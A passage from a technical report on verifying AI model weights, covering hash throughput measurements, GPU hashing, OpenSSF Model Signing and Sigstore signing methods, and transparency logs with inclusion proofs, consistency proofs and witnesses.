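| 1 GB chunks | 150 | Hash up to 1 GB | Possible with the manifest |
| Merkle tree, 8 KB blocks | 17 million | Hash one block and about 25 pairs of digests | Possible with about 25 digests |
| Lattice hash, 8 KB blocks | 17 million | Hash the old and new blocks | Not possible |

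A lattice digest can't confirm a single block because anybody can invent a sum for the other blocks that makes the total match. Its fast updates are also of little use for a finished release, which isn't supposed to change, or during full training, when nearly every weight changes at each step. They are more useful for datasets. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system for hashing models and datasets on graphics processors, keeps a running lattice sum for each data supplier. Training software can then shuffle the examples and mix several suppliers' data, and each supplier's final total will still be correct.

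Lattice digests have to be long because an attacker who can slightly alter millions of blocks can search for a combination whose sum matches the published one. In 2002, David Wagner showed how to do this far faster than by trial and error, in roughly $2^{2\sqrt{b}}$ steps for a sum of $b$ bits. Sentry uses lattice digests of 64 bytes, or 512 bits, so the attack takes about $2^{45}$ steps, which is within reach of an ordinary computing cluster. Large models make the attack easier to set up, since changing the last bit of a weight hardly affects the output. Facebook's Folly library, on which Gan and Ghodsi based their version, uses 2,048 bytes, for which the same formula gives $2^{256}$ steps. Sentry's Merkle trees do not have this weakness.

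### Disk speed and hash speed

Parallel hashing helps only if the processor is the bottleneck. It may often not be, since according to Sigstore's documentation, BLAKE3 may run faster with a single worker when the files are on a hard disk drive.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how long hashing takes for KServe, open-source software that runs models on clusters of servers. The tests ran on a rented Amazon server with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB/s (131 MB/s). The server downloaded files of almost entirely random bytes from a storage service on the same machine. One version of the test only downloaded the files, another computed SHA-256 during the download, and a third reread the files after the download to hash them. The times for 140 GB are medians of five runs.

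| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

At 140 GB, hashing during the download made no measurable difference (under 0.1%), while a separate pass added 53%. Dividing the size by the extra time gives the speed of that pass:

$$\frac{140{,}000\ \text{MB}}{3{,}406.8\ \text{s} - 2{,}220.4\ \text{s}} \approx 118\ \text{MB/s}$$

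That is 90% of the disk's limit. The processor was mostly waiting for data, and a faster hash function would have saved almost nothing.

The 14 GB test supports this reading. Its second pass took 13.3 seconds, or about 1,050 MB/s, eight times what the disk could deliver. The data must have come from memory, where the operating system keeps recently used files if they fit. So this processor could compute SHA-256 at about 1 GB/s or more when the data arrived fast enough, and at that rate the 140 GB would have taken a little over two minutes.

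Hashing during the download adds little time only if the hash can keep up, so Kliukovkin's description of it as "free at any scale that matters" is too general. The 140 GB download ran at only 63 MB/s, probably because the storage service was reading from the same disk that the download was writing to. A hash that runs at 1 GB/s per core easily keeps up with that, but a server downloading at 5 GB/s would need at least five cores hashing separate files or chunks. Hashing during the download is still sound practical advice, and Kliukovkin's proposed integrity check for KServe would do this.

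A server that runs a language model from a local copy has no download to hash, but it has to read all the weights from disk before it can answer anything, and it can hash them as it does so. In one of Kliukovkin's tests, a server with a cached 140 GB package was ready in 11.7 seconds, and reading the package again to hash it would have added about 20 minutes on that disk. That startup time is unrealistic for a language model because the package contained a tiny working model and 140 GB of filler that the server never had to load. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model right after the download and again just before loading it. Neither check needs a separate pass over the disk if the software hashes the bytes as it downloads or loads them.

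### Hashing in GPU memory

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and thousands of small cores. Some servers load weights from storage straight into that memory, so the main processor never handles them. Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the GPU. One thread hashes each 8,192-byte block of a tensor. Other threads then combine the digests, either in pairs as a Merkle tree or by adding them up as a lattice hash.

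Model-loading software scatters a model's layers around GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tested three ways to hash them. Copying all the layers into one continuous block is simple but needs as much extra memory as the model itself. Hashing each layer separately is usually slowest, but it gives every layer its own digest, so a developer who retrains only a few layers can show that the others are unchanged. Reading the layers in place, using a lookup table of their addresses, was fastest in most tests and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the largest model.

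That model was GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. Hashing it on the main processor, a 64-core AMD Threadripper, took up to 26 seconds depending on the hash function. Gan and Ghodsi compared this with an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory:

| Hashing method on the GPU | Speedup over the main processor |
|---|---|
| Merkle tree with SHA-256 | 1.1 to 30 times |
| Merkle tree with SHA-3 | Up to 269 times |
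| Lattice hash | 5 to 500 times |

SHA-256 gained least because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Its best speedup on an A100, a data-center GPU, was 52 times. The speedup of up to 269 times for SHA-3 therefore partly reflects how slowly the CPU computes it.

The comparison also favors the GPU because, for SHA-256 and SHA-3, the CPU hashed the model as one long sequence, which used only one of its 64 cores, while the GPU computed a hash tree. Hashing separate chunks on all the CPU's cores might have closed most of the gap for SHA-256.

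If the 26 seconds was for SHA-3, the GPU finished in about a tenth of a second, a rate of nearly 90 GB/s. Ordinary disks supply data far more slowly, so GPU hashing won't speed up the first load of a model much. But it makes it practical to check weights that are already in memory, even several times a day on a working server.

The same figures may not hold for the example release, which has 44 times as many parameters as GPT2-XL. Its 140 GB would need at least three A6000s, and the software would have to combine digests from all of them in an agreed order, which Gan and Ghodsi did not test.

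*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes a design for hashing models that exceed the GPU's memory. The software loads one chunk at a time, hashes it and frees the memory. It then builds a Merkle tree from the chunk digests and compares the root with the expected one. The hashing code is written in SYCL, a programming standard that works across different makers' GPUs, and is tuned for Intel's.

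Checking the weights on the GPU is also meant to improve security. If the main processor checks a file and the GPU uses it later, an intruder has time to change the weights in between, and checking them on the GPU would shorten that gap. But to protect the check from someone who controls the server, the design relies on Intel TDX Connect, a hardware feature that the paper lists as a future addition.

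Spoczynski and Melara's performance claims are hard to use. They write that GPU hashing cuts the time for a 100 GB model "from minutes to seconds", but give no timing for a particular model on a particular GPU. They also claim "sub-millisecond latency per gigabyte", but at the 32 GB/s they quote for the connection to the GPU, transferring a gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds. Their estimates for ordinary processors are inconsistent too. They expect hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each to take 50 to 100 hours, which implies 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s. At that speed a 100 GB model takes about a minute, but elsewhere they say "several minutes".

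The sample code also falls short of the paper's design. It reads the file to hash it, then opens it again to load the model. This leaves the gap between hashing and loading that the design is meant to close, and may require reading the file from disk twice.

### File digests and tensor digests

A digest computed over tensors in GPU memory will not match the digest of the file they came from, even if the weights are unchanged. The file has a header, which the GPU never receives. Sentry also computes a tree over 8 KB blocks, whose root differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the same bytes. Sentry's own layouts also generally produce different digests. When the software copies all the layers together, a block can contain the end of one layer and the start of the next, but when it reads them in place, every layer starts a new block.

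Loading can change the bytes too. Many programs convert weights to another number type, merge several matrices into one to save time, or divide a matrix among several GPUs. A tensor digest is therefore useful only if it comes with a full description of the tensors, their order and number type, the block size, and the type of tree.

A developer who wants people to be able to check downloads and running servers has to publish both file digests and a tensor digest, preferably in one signed statement. Anyone with the files can then confirm that the digests belong together by checking the file digests, loading the model as described and computing the tensor digest. If the developer publishes only file digests, a server operator who hashes the weights in GPU memory has nothing to compare the result with.

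### Costs at a terabyte

Some models are much larger than the example. A model with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 1 TB. Let $S$ be the size of the model, $B$ the speed at which the disk or network delivers it, $H$ the hashing speed of one core, and $k$ the number of cores working on separate pieces. If the software hashes the data during a transfer that has to happen anyway, the added time is about

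$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{S}{kH} - \frac{S}{B}\right)$$

If it makes a separate pass, the added time is about

$$\max\left(\frac{S}{kH},\ \frac{S}{B}\right)$$

With $H$ at 1.05 GB/s, the speed implied by Kliukovkin's 14 GB test, the main costs for 1 TB look like this:

| Task | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|
| Hash on one core, with data always available | 16 minutes |
| Hash on eight cores, with data always available | 2 minutes |
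| Read again from Kliukovkin's disk, at 131 MB/s | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Read again from a fast solid-state drive, at 5 GB/s | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Send to a GPU at 32 GB/s | 31 seconds |

Hashing takes very little time with a few cores, and doing it during a transfer removes most of the remaining delay. The manifest is also small. With 1 GB chunks, a terabyte needs about a thousand entries, which fit in a few hundred kilobytes.

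Hashing still takes a long time when the weights have to be read only for that purpose. An auditor checking an archive of 100 checkpoints of 1 TB each would need about five and a half hours with the fast drive and almost nine days with the slow disk. If the company hashes each checkpoint as it saves it, the auditor can avoid much of this reading, but then has to trust those digests or recompute a sample.

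File-based, chunk-based and tensor-based roots of the same model will always differ, regardless of hardware speed, so readers need a published rule to know which one to compute.

Hashing takes too little time to justify omitting a digest from an evaluation. An evaluator has to load the weights before running test T, and hashing the 140 GB during that load takes a little over two minutes of one core's time, most or all of which would otherwise be spent waiting for the disk. The evaluator can then record which weights produced the 81% result.

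## Signing the manifest

Anybody can compute a root digest, so the developer signs the manifest to show who issued it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in which one signature covers all of a model's files. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of the signing software on April 4, 2025. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced the format as a standard separate from the software. Maruseac, who leads the project, said in OpenSSF's interview *Signing the Future* (2026) that the existing tools were all in Python and that a separate specification lets people write compatible ones in Go, C++ or Rust.

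### Three layers

An OMS signature is a small JSON file with three layers, one inside another. The innermost is an in-toto statement containing the manifest. For the example release it would look roughly like this, with shortened digests and type names:

```json
{
  "_type": "Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-70b", "digest": { "sha256": "a96e...20f4" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
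  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "ignore_paths": ["README.md"]
    },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "chat_template.jinja", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "e83b...04c9" },
      { "name": "config.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "15fa...d270" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The real list has 34 entries. The subject is the root digest that leaves out file names. The README for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes a layout from an earlier trial format, in which every file is a separate subject.

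The middle layer is a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which holds the statement, its type and the signature. The software doesn't sign the statement $p$ alone. It first joins it to its type $t$ and to the lengths of both in bytes, with a space between the parts:

$$\texttt{DSSEv1} \;\; \text{len}(t) \;\; t \;\; \text{len}(p) \;\; p$$

For an in-toto statement, the signed string begins `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json`. Because the signature covers the type, nobody can pass the statement off as another kind of message. The string also includes the lengths of the type and the statement, which fix where each ends. The envelope stores the statement in base64, an encoding that survives copying, and the reader's software checks the signature against the exact decoded bytes before interpreting them. Otherwise, a program that changed the spacing of the JSON would break the signature.

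The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a reader needs to check the signature. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the bundle contains a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with details of a log entry, depending on how the developer signed. As with any signature, the reader still has to learn from another source whose key it is.

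The whole file is on the order of 10 KB for the 140 GB release. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers DSSE because it is simpler than PKCS#7 and COSE, two older signature formats with more features, though it considers the older formats better suited to complex workflows.

### Why the signature is a separate file

The signature usually goes in a separate file called `model.sig`, next to the weights. Putting it inside a weight file would change the digest that it signs, the same problem as with a model card that states the root digest of its own release. A model format could reserve a field for the signature and leave it out of the hash, but the Coalition for Secure AI points out that developers would have to adapt a growing number of formats. A detached signature works with any format and leaves the files unchanged.

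Developers could instead sign each file separately. Red Hat objects that users could then mix signed files from different releases, such as this year's weights and last year's chat template, and every signature would still pass verification. A single signature over the complete list of files prevents this.

Red Hat also argues against signing the model as a single block, because developers would have to sign everything again after a small change and readers would have to load the whole model into memory. These arguments are weaker, because hashing doesn't require the whole model in memory and an OMS signature also needs replacing when one configuration file changes. The manifest only saves the developer from rehashing the other 33 files.

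A separate signature file is easy to lose. If somebody deletes `model.sig` from a copy of the release, the copy looks as if it was never signed. Readers will notice only if they expect a signature, so the model card should say that the release is signed.

### Changes since version 1.0

When a check failed in version 1.0, the command-line tool also reported that verification had passed and exited with a success code, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. An automated pipeline that relied on that exit code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug and restored support for some older signatures. Maruseac recalled in the interview that version 1.0 had caused compatibility problems for early adopters who had put one of the project's trial formats into production.

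Version 1.1.0, released in October 2025, records in the signature which files the developer left out, and the checking software skips the same files. Readers of a card that states the root digest therefore no longer have to find the list of exclusions elsewhere. The release also added support for hardware-held keys, private Sigstore installations and BLAKE3.

Another new option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, makes the software ignore files that aren't in the manifest. This is useful if a folder contains notes or temporary files, but somebody could also add an adapter or code that the software ignores and the loading program picks up. A reader who wants to check a whole release should leave the option off.

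Version 1.1.1 followed on October 10, 2025, and fixed an error caused by the library's default signing settings. In July 2026, Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon. The plan for version 2 is to keep many signed claims about a model in one file. An early proposal puts each claim on its own line, which would let someone delete an inconvenient claim. The project is still discussing the format.

### Keys that the developer keeps

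The software offers several ways to sign the same statement, and they differ mainly in how a reader learns whose signature it is.

The simplest way to sign manifests is for the developer to use one long-lived key pair for every release. Readers with a trustworthy copy of the public key can check releases offline. But a stolen private key is hard to recover from. The thief can sign anything, and because the signatures have no independent timestamp, readers can't tell the thief's signatures from the developer's earlier ones. The developer has to get every reader to drop the old key, then sign all past releases again with a new one.

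A certificate is an authority's statement that a key belongs to a named organization. The authority may be commercial or part of the organization itself. Readers who trust the authority can accept a new key without obtaining it separately. If a key is stolen, the authority can revoke its certificate, but readers who are offline won't learn of the revocation.

NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalog with a private key and publishes a certificate for checking them. Users who follow NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* download this certificate from the same catalog service that supplies the models and signatures. An intruder who controlled the service could replace all three, and the check would still pass. Users are safer if they compare the certificate with a copy obtained earlier or from another source.

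A hardware device can hold the private key and compute signatures without releasing it. An intruder on the connected computer may still be able to send it a malicious manifest to sign, but can't copy the key and use it later. The device normally requires a PIN. Sigstore's software can read the PIN from a file, which makes automated signing easier, but an intruder on that computer would then be likely to find it. Readers still check the signature with an ordinary public key or certificate.

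In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. The Coalition for Secure AI names the attack as an example of leaked signing keys, which isn't quite right. Keeping the key in a hardware device would not have prevented the attack, because the device would have signed the altered software too.

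### Keyless signing

Sigstore's keyless signing does use a key, but only for a few minutes. The developer runs one command and logs in, and the software does the rest:

1. The login provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, issues a token, a short-lived signed message confirming that the user controls, say, `release@example.com`. An automated training job can get a token for its own identity.
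2. The software creates a temporary key pair on the developer's machine.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, along with a signature that proves it holds the private key. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to the email address. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes.
4. The software signs the envelope with the private key.
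5. It submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which returns a timestamp and a proof that the log contains the entry. The software no longer needs the private key and can discard it.

The certificate expires long before most people download the model. This doesn't matter, because the reader's software checks that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

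The developer has no long-lived key to steal, but a thief who gets into the developer's login account can obtain genuine certificates in the developer's name until the developer regains control. Recovery is still easier than with a stolen long-lived key, because every signature has a timestamp. The developer can find the thief's entries in the log and warn readers about them, and signatures from before the theft remain valid.

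Readers have to trust more parties, because a dishonest login provider could issue a token for anyone's address, and Fulcio could issue a certificate without a token. Readers can check the signature offline because the bundle contains the certificate and the log's proof, but they need a stored copy of Sigstore's public keys, which they must update when the keys change.

| Method | Whom readers trust, besides the signer | After a theft | Checking offline |
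|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Whoever gave them the public key | All signatures with that key are in doubt | Easy |
| Organization's certificate | The certificate authority | The authority revokes the certificate | Easy, but readers miss revocations |
| Hardware-held key | Same as for a key or certificate | The thief can sign only with access to the device | Same as for a key or certificate |
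| Keyless | The login provider, Fulcio and Rekor | The thief can sign until the owner recovers the account | Possible with a stored copy of Sigstore's keys |

The public version of Sigstore is a poor choice for developers who train models on machines without internet access, or who don't want a public log to show that they signed unreleased checkpoints. They can run a private installation, but then outsiders can't inspect the log unless the developer lets them.

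Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default for every training pipeline. Maruseac's reason for keeping the other methods is that many companies already have a signing system and don't want to replace it just to add models.

### What a valid signature leaves open

An OMS signature ties a list of files to a key or identity, and that list doesn't include the 81% figure. If the manifest includes the model card, the signature also covers the card's text, but that doesn't make the figure true. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a valid signature doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact either. A developer who ran test T five times could sign the best score and leave out the other four.

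The signature also can't show what happened to the weights before the developer signed them. Google (2025) presents model signing as a guarantee that users can trust a model, on the large assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company signs just before publication, so its signature would not expose an earlier change.

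Readers also can't tell from a signature whether a thief was using the signer's account. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveys registries, the sites from which programmers download software packages. When a registry signs what people upload, its signature protects users from copies altered later. But if a thief uses a stolen access token to upload a malicious release, the registry signs it just as it would a genuine one. A model hub that signs uploads automatically has the same problem. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a model hub.

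More detailed records can help investigators after an attack. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package. Nesbitt describes how the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process, which the attackers had got into, so their attestations were valid and accurate about where the releases came from. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and investigators could tell the two batches apart because the later one had no attestations.

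The developer may also have signed another set of weights under the same name and version. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that logging signatures in Rekor lets users be sure they are getting the same model as everyone else. This claim is too strong, because proof that the log contains one signature doesn't rule out a second, and somebody has to search the log to find it.

### The argument over Sigstore

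The position paper by Meiklejohn and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is the fullest argument for using Sigstore with models. They argue that technical measures can't prevent many attacks on model hubs, because attackers rely on leaked tokens or on tricking people with familiar names, so the realistic aim is to detect attacks. Their example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps website owners discover certificates wrongly issued in their name.

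Their main argument against long-lived keys is that few developers use them. Hugging Face lets developers sign commits with keys they manage themselves, but fewer than 2% of its models have such signatures. PyPI, the Python package registry, stopped supporting signatures made with PGP, an older signing system. Few developers used them, and outsiders couldn't verify a significant share of those that existed. With Sigstore, developers don't have to manage keys, and a hub could run it automatically when they upload a model.

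Meiklejohn and colleagues also measured how long signing takes, to answer the objection that it is impractical for large models. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing the 2.3 TB repository of Llama-3.1-405B took 1,941 seconds. Signing added only 0.6 seconds, mostly for contacting Rekor. Checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. The time required is therefore a weak objection for anyone who can afford to run the model.

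The paper also responds to the objection that signing would be premature while the tools are still unstable. It argues that hubs can adopt signing first, without waiting for changes to the software that trains and runs models. The bug in version 1.0 and the early compatibility problems gave the objection some weight in 2025. It has less now, although the package record for version 1.1.1 still classifies the software as "alpha".

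Some critics dislike Sigstore's dependence on a central service. Collin Funk asked on the oss-security mailing list whether Sigstore requires a central Rekor log. Simon Josefsson (2026) replied that it does, but did not consider this a major problem because outsiders can monitor the log. His own complaint was that people building newer signing tools have given up on the problem of distributing public keys.

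Keyless signing reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. IBM signs its Granite models this way, and a reader has to know that the correct identity is `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, confirmed by IBM's own login service. An ibm.com email address is much easier to recognize than a string of random characters, but the reader still has to get it from somewhere, in this case the *Signature verification* page of IBM's documentation.

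A further objection, from *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), is that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. This omission matters for ordinary software, where a program may fetch a package with the right name from the wrong registry. It matters less to someone checking a disclosure, because the digests and the signer's identity are the same wherever the files came from.

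### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA was the first large adopter. It reports that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalog. In its security documentation for enterprise software, NVIDIA says only that it has "started signing" models in the catalog and eventually wants to cover all of them. Both statements can be true if the catalog also contains older models or models from other publishers.

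NVIDIA's examples of signed models include its copies of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on such a copy confirms that NVIDIA published those files. To find out whether they match Meta's release, a reader would have to compare them with digests from Meta.

Google's work with Kaggle, its site for sharing datasets and models, began as an experiment. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a version in which Kaggle automatically signs a model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. The study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but also calls the work a prototype. In July 2026, Maruseac said that signing and checking worked on Kaggle and that the collaboration was ongoing.

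IBM still labels its Granite signatures experimental. Red Hat has its own build of the signing tool, which PyPI (2026) listed as a technology preview in April.

On Hugging Face, developers can add an OMS signature file to the repository. They can also sign their commits, which covers the weights indirectly through the digests in the pointer files. Few seem to do either. Arif and colleagues write that open model hubs rarely have signatures over a whole release, because developers treat templates and configuration files as code they can keep changing. Maruseac still lists adoption by model hubs as future work. The project's own accounts of its adoption don't mention Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba signing their open-weight models in this format.

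Signature checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin found that operators who serve models still have to verify signatures by hand when they download a model. The closest thing to an automatic check was a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of servers. It verifies a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts, but only for programs that the operator has labeled for checking. Red Hat includes it in one of its products. NVIDIA's packaged models automatically compare their files with stored checksums, but the user has to check the signature separately by finding the exact model version, downloading the model, signature and certificate, and running the verification command.

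Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually check the signature whenever they load a model, and stop loading if the check fails. This would give some protection to users who never check signatures themselves.

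## Recording the signature in a public log and watching the log

A valid signature doesn't show what else the developer has signed. The developer of the example release could sign one manifest for the weights on its download page and another for slightly different weights that it gives a regulator, and both signatures would be valid. The website transparency.dev, which covers public logs, describes the same weakness in a hypothetical download service whose users compare a file's checksum before installing it. If the server sends a few users a different file and a matching checksum, their comparison still succeeds.

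A transparency log exposes the second signature if readers reject signatures that aren't in the log and someone monitors the log. A dated entry also makes a signature harder to disown. A developer who regrets a statement might claim that a thief signed it with a stolen key, but this claim fails if the entry is older than the theft.

### Certificate Transparency

The idea comes from the web. A browser trusts a website's certificate because one of many certificate authorities signed it. In 2011, intruders compromised one of these authorities, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates. Website owners had no list of the certificates issued in their names.

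*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified public logs to provide such a list. An authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed promise that the log will include it within a fixed time. The website presents this promise with its certificate, and browsers must reject certificates that come without one. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs let the people named in a bad certificate find out about it but, as Laurie and colleagues acknowledge, don't prevent an authority from issuing one.

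Browser makers took years to enforce the rule. Google's Chrome began in 2015 with one class of certificates. In 2016 it added all new certificates from Symantec, an authority that had issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, and in 2018 it extended the rule to every authority. Firefox followed on desktop computers in 2025.

Browsers show an error when a website's certificate isn't logged, so the site's owner quickly gets a new one. Model signing has no such enforcement, so a model without a log entry loads like any other.

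### Proving that an entry is in the log

The operator builds a Merkle tree over the log's entries so that readers can check one entry without downloading the whole log. The operator also regularly signs a checkpoint, a short note giving the number of entries and the tree's root hash.

Take a log with eight entries, $e_1$ to $e_8$, in which $e_3$ records the signature on the example release. Let $h_i$ be the hash of entry $e_i$, and let $h_{1..4}$ be the hash in the tree that covers entries 1 to 4. To prove that $e_3$ is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{1..2}$ and $h_{5..8}$. The reader computes

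$$h_3 = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, e_3)$$

$$h_{3..4} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$$

$$h_{1..4} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1..2} \,\|\, h_{3..4})$$

$$\text{root} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1..4} \,\|\, h_{5..8})$$

and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. This is an inclusion proof.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a billion entries the proof needs at most

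$$\lceil \log_2 10^9 \rceil = 30 \text{ hashes}, \qquad 30 \times 32 = 960 \text{ bytes}$$

Some existing logs are this large. Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* lists about 1.47 billion certificate entries, divided among several trees. The proof fits easily in the signature file.

### Proving that nobody has rewritten the log

An inclusion proof shows only that an entry was in the log at one moment. The operator could later drop an embarrassing entry and sign a new root over the rest. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that a newer tree begins with exactly the entries of an older one.

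Suppose a reader kept the checkpoint from when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The operator supplies $h_{1..4}$, $h_{5..6}$ and $h_{7..8}$. The reader first uses two of them to recompute the old root:

$$R_6 = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1..4} \,\|\, h_{5..6})$$

If this matches the old checkpoint, the reader uses all three to compute the new one:

$$R_8 = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1..4} \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{5..6} \,\|\, h_{7..8}))$$

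If the operator has altered $e_3$ in the meantime, the new tree contains a different $h_{1..4}$, and neither the old value nor the new one produces both roots. To pass both checks, the operator would have to find a collision in the hash function. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of $n$ entries needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes. For a billion entries that is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

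### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can pass all these checks by keeping two versions of the log, which is called a split view. Both have the same first six entries. In the public's version, $e_7$ is the signature on the released weights, and in the regulator's version it is the signature on the other weights. The operator only appends to each version, so everyone gets valid inclusion and consistency proofs.

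A developer needs the operator's help or signing key to create a split view of somebody else's log. But a developer that runs its own private log is the operator, so outsiders have more reason to worry about split views there.

Two readers who compare checkpoints will notice the split, because they have different signed roots for the same number of entries. Most readers never compare checkpoints, so separate services called witnesses do it for them. A witness stores the latest checkpoint of each log it follows. According to the documentation of one witness program on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go software, the witness gets a new checkpoint and a proof that it is consistent with the previous one. If the proof is valid, the witness countersigns the new checkpoint and publishes it. The witness may have to take the first checkpoint on trust. Once an honest witness has signed one version of a log,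 it will not sign a conflicting one.

transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends requiring signatures from some number $N$ of a fixed set of $M$ witnesses. For a split view, the operator needs $N$ signatures on each version, so the number of witnesses that sign both is at least

$$2N - M$$

Every witness that signs both versions must be dishonest or compromised. With 15 witnesses and $N = 8$, a single bad witness could be enough. Raising $N$ to 12 means the operator needs at least nine, but readers will reject new checkpoints whenever four or more witnesses are offline. If $N$ is 7 or less, the operator may not need any bad witnesses, because it can show each version to a different group of witnesses.

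Readers' software needs a way to determine which witnesses to trust. In Sigsum, another logging system, each verifier has a policy that lists the keys of logs and witnesses and sets the number of signatures required, as Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains.

The witnesses should also be independent of each other. transparency.dev counts 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small purpose-built machines kept by volunteers or other trusted custodians. But Google's TrustFabric team operates the network, so the devices offer much less protection than 15 unrelated organizations would. transparency.dev calls for more independent operators. It also notes that witnesses don't check what the entries contain. They will countersign a log that includes malicious models as long as no entries have been removed.

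Readers can also require a signature to appear in several logs, but this works only if the software counts the logs correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking Sigstore signatures. The library counted entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw.

### Rekor v1 and v2

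Sigstore runs two versions of its public log, Rekor. The older one is a live database that people query entry by entry. Version 2, which became generally available on October 10, 2025, stores the tree and its entries in static files called tiles. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (2025) gives lower cost as a main reason for the change, since ordinary web caches can deliver static files. The new log also handles uploads in batches, so signers wait a few seconds for an inclusion proof.

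Version 2 no longer supplies timestamps, so signers have to get them from a timestamp authority, a service that takes a digest, adds the time and signs both. Keyless signatures need a timestamp because their certificates expire within minutes. Sigstore runs a public timestamp authority, but signers can choose another. A timestamp proves that something existed by a certain time, which is useful for a test plan logged before the test. The thing may have been created much earlier.

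Version 2 is still not the default. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Sigstore (2026) expected the public service to switch "in the coming months", but it later dropped this plan and now says that version 1 will remain the default "for the foreseeable future". Older verification software can't check version 2 entries, so users would have to upgrade it before a switch. They will also need to change their software for the coming move to signatures that resist quantum computers, and the project hopes to limit the disruption by waiting. Anyone can already choose version 2, and current software in the main programming languages can check its entries.

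Quantum computers threaten logs because they could break the keys that sign checkpoints. Sigstore developers note that an attacker who recovers Rekor's key could forge a checkpoint for a split view, and could forge the witnesses' signatures in the same way. Quantum-resistant signatures create a related problem for the web because they are large and each certificate involves several. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the log into the certificate itself to save space.

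It is less clear whether witnesses countersign the public Rekor v2 log. Sigstore promised this "soon" in October 2025, and its November release notes for version 2.0.1 of the software include the line "Enable log witnessing". NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists integrated witnessing among the log's features. But these statements are about the software, and no Sigstore announcement confirms that the public log's checkpoints have witness signatures.

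Few witnesses seemed ready for production use in 2026. In April, transparency.dev listed Google's development and staging witnesses, with the production witness still in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists testing and staging witnesses. An earlier Google network did follow Sigstore's log, but that protects readers only if their software checks for the network's signatures. Anyone can check whether a current Rekor checkpoint has signatures besides the log's own. If it doesn't, readers are trusting Sigstore not to show them a split view.

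Sources also disagree about how often Sigstore replaces the version 2 log to keep its size manageable. NVIDIA describes a new log every year, while the project's README, Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, gives a figure of about six months. The README is the better source because Sigstore runs the log. The first log's address, which begins with `log2025-1`, also leaves room for a second in the same year. But the README gives no date for the next log, so six months is best read as a plan. Users don't need to know the exact interval because their software can get the current address from Sigstore's configuration files.

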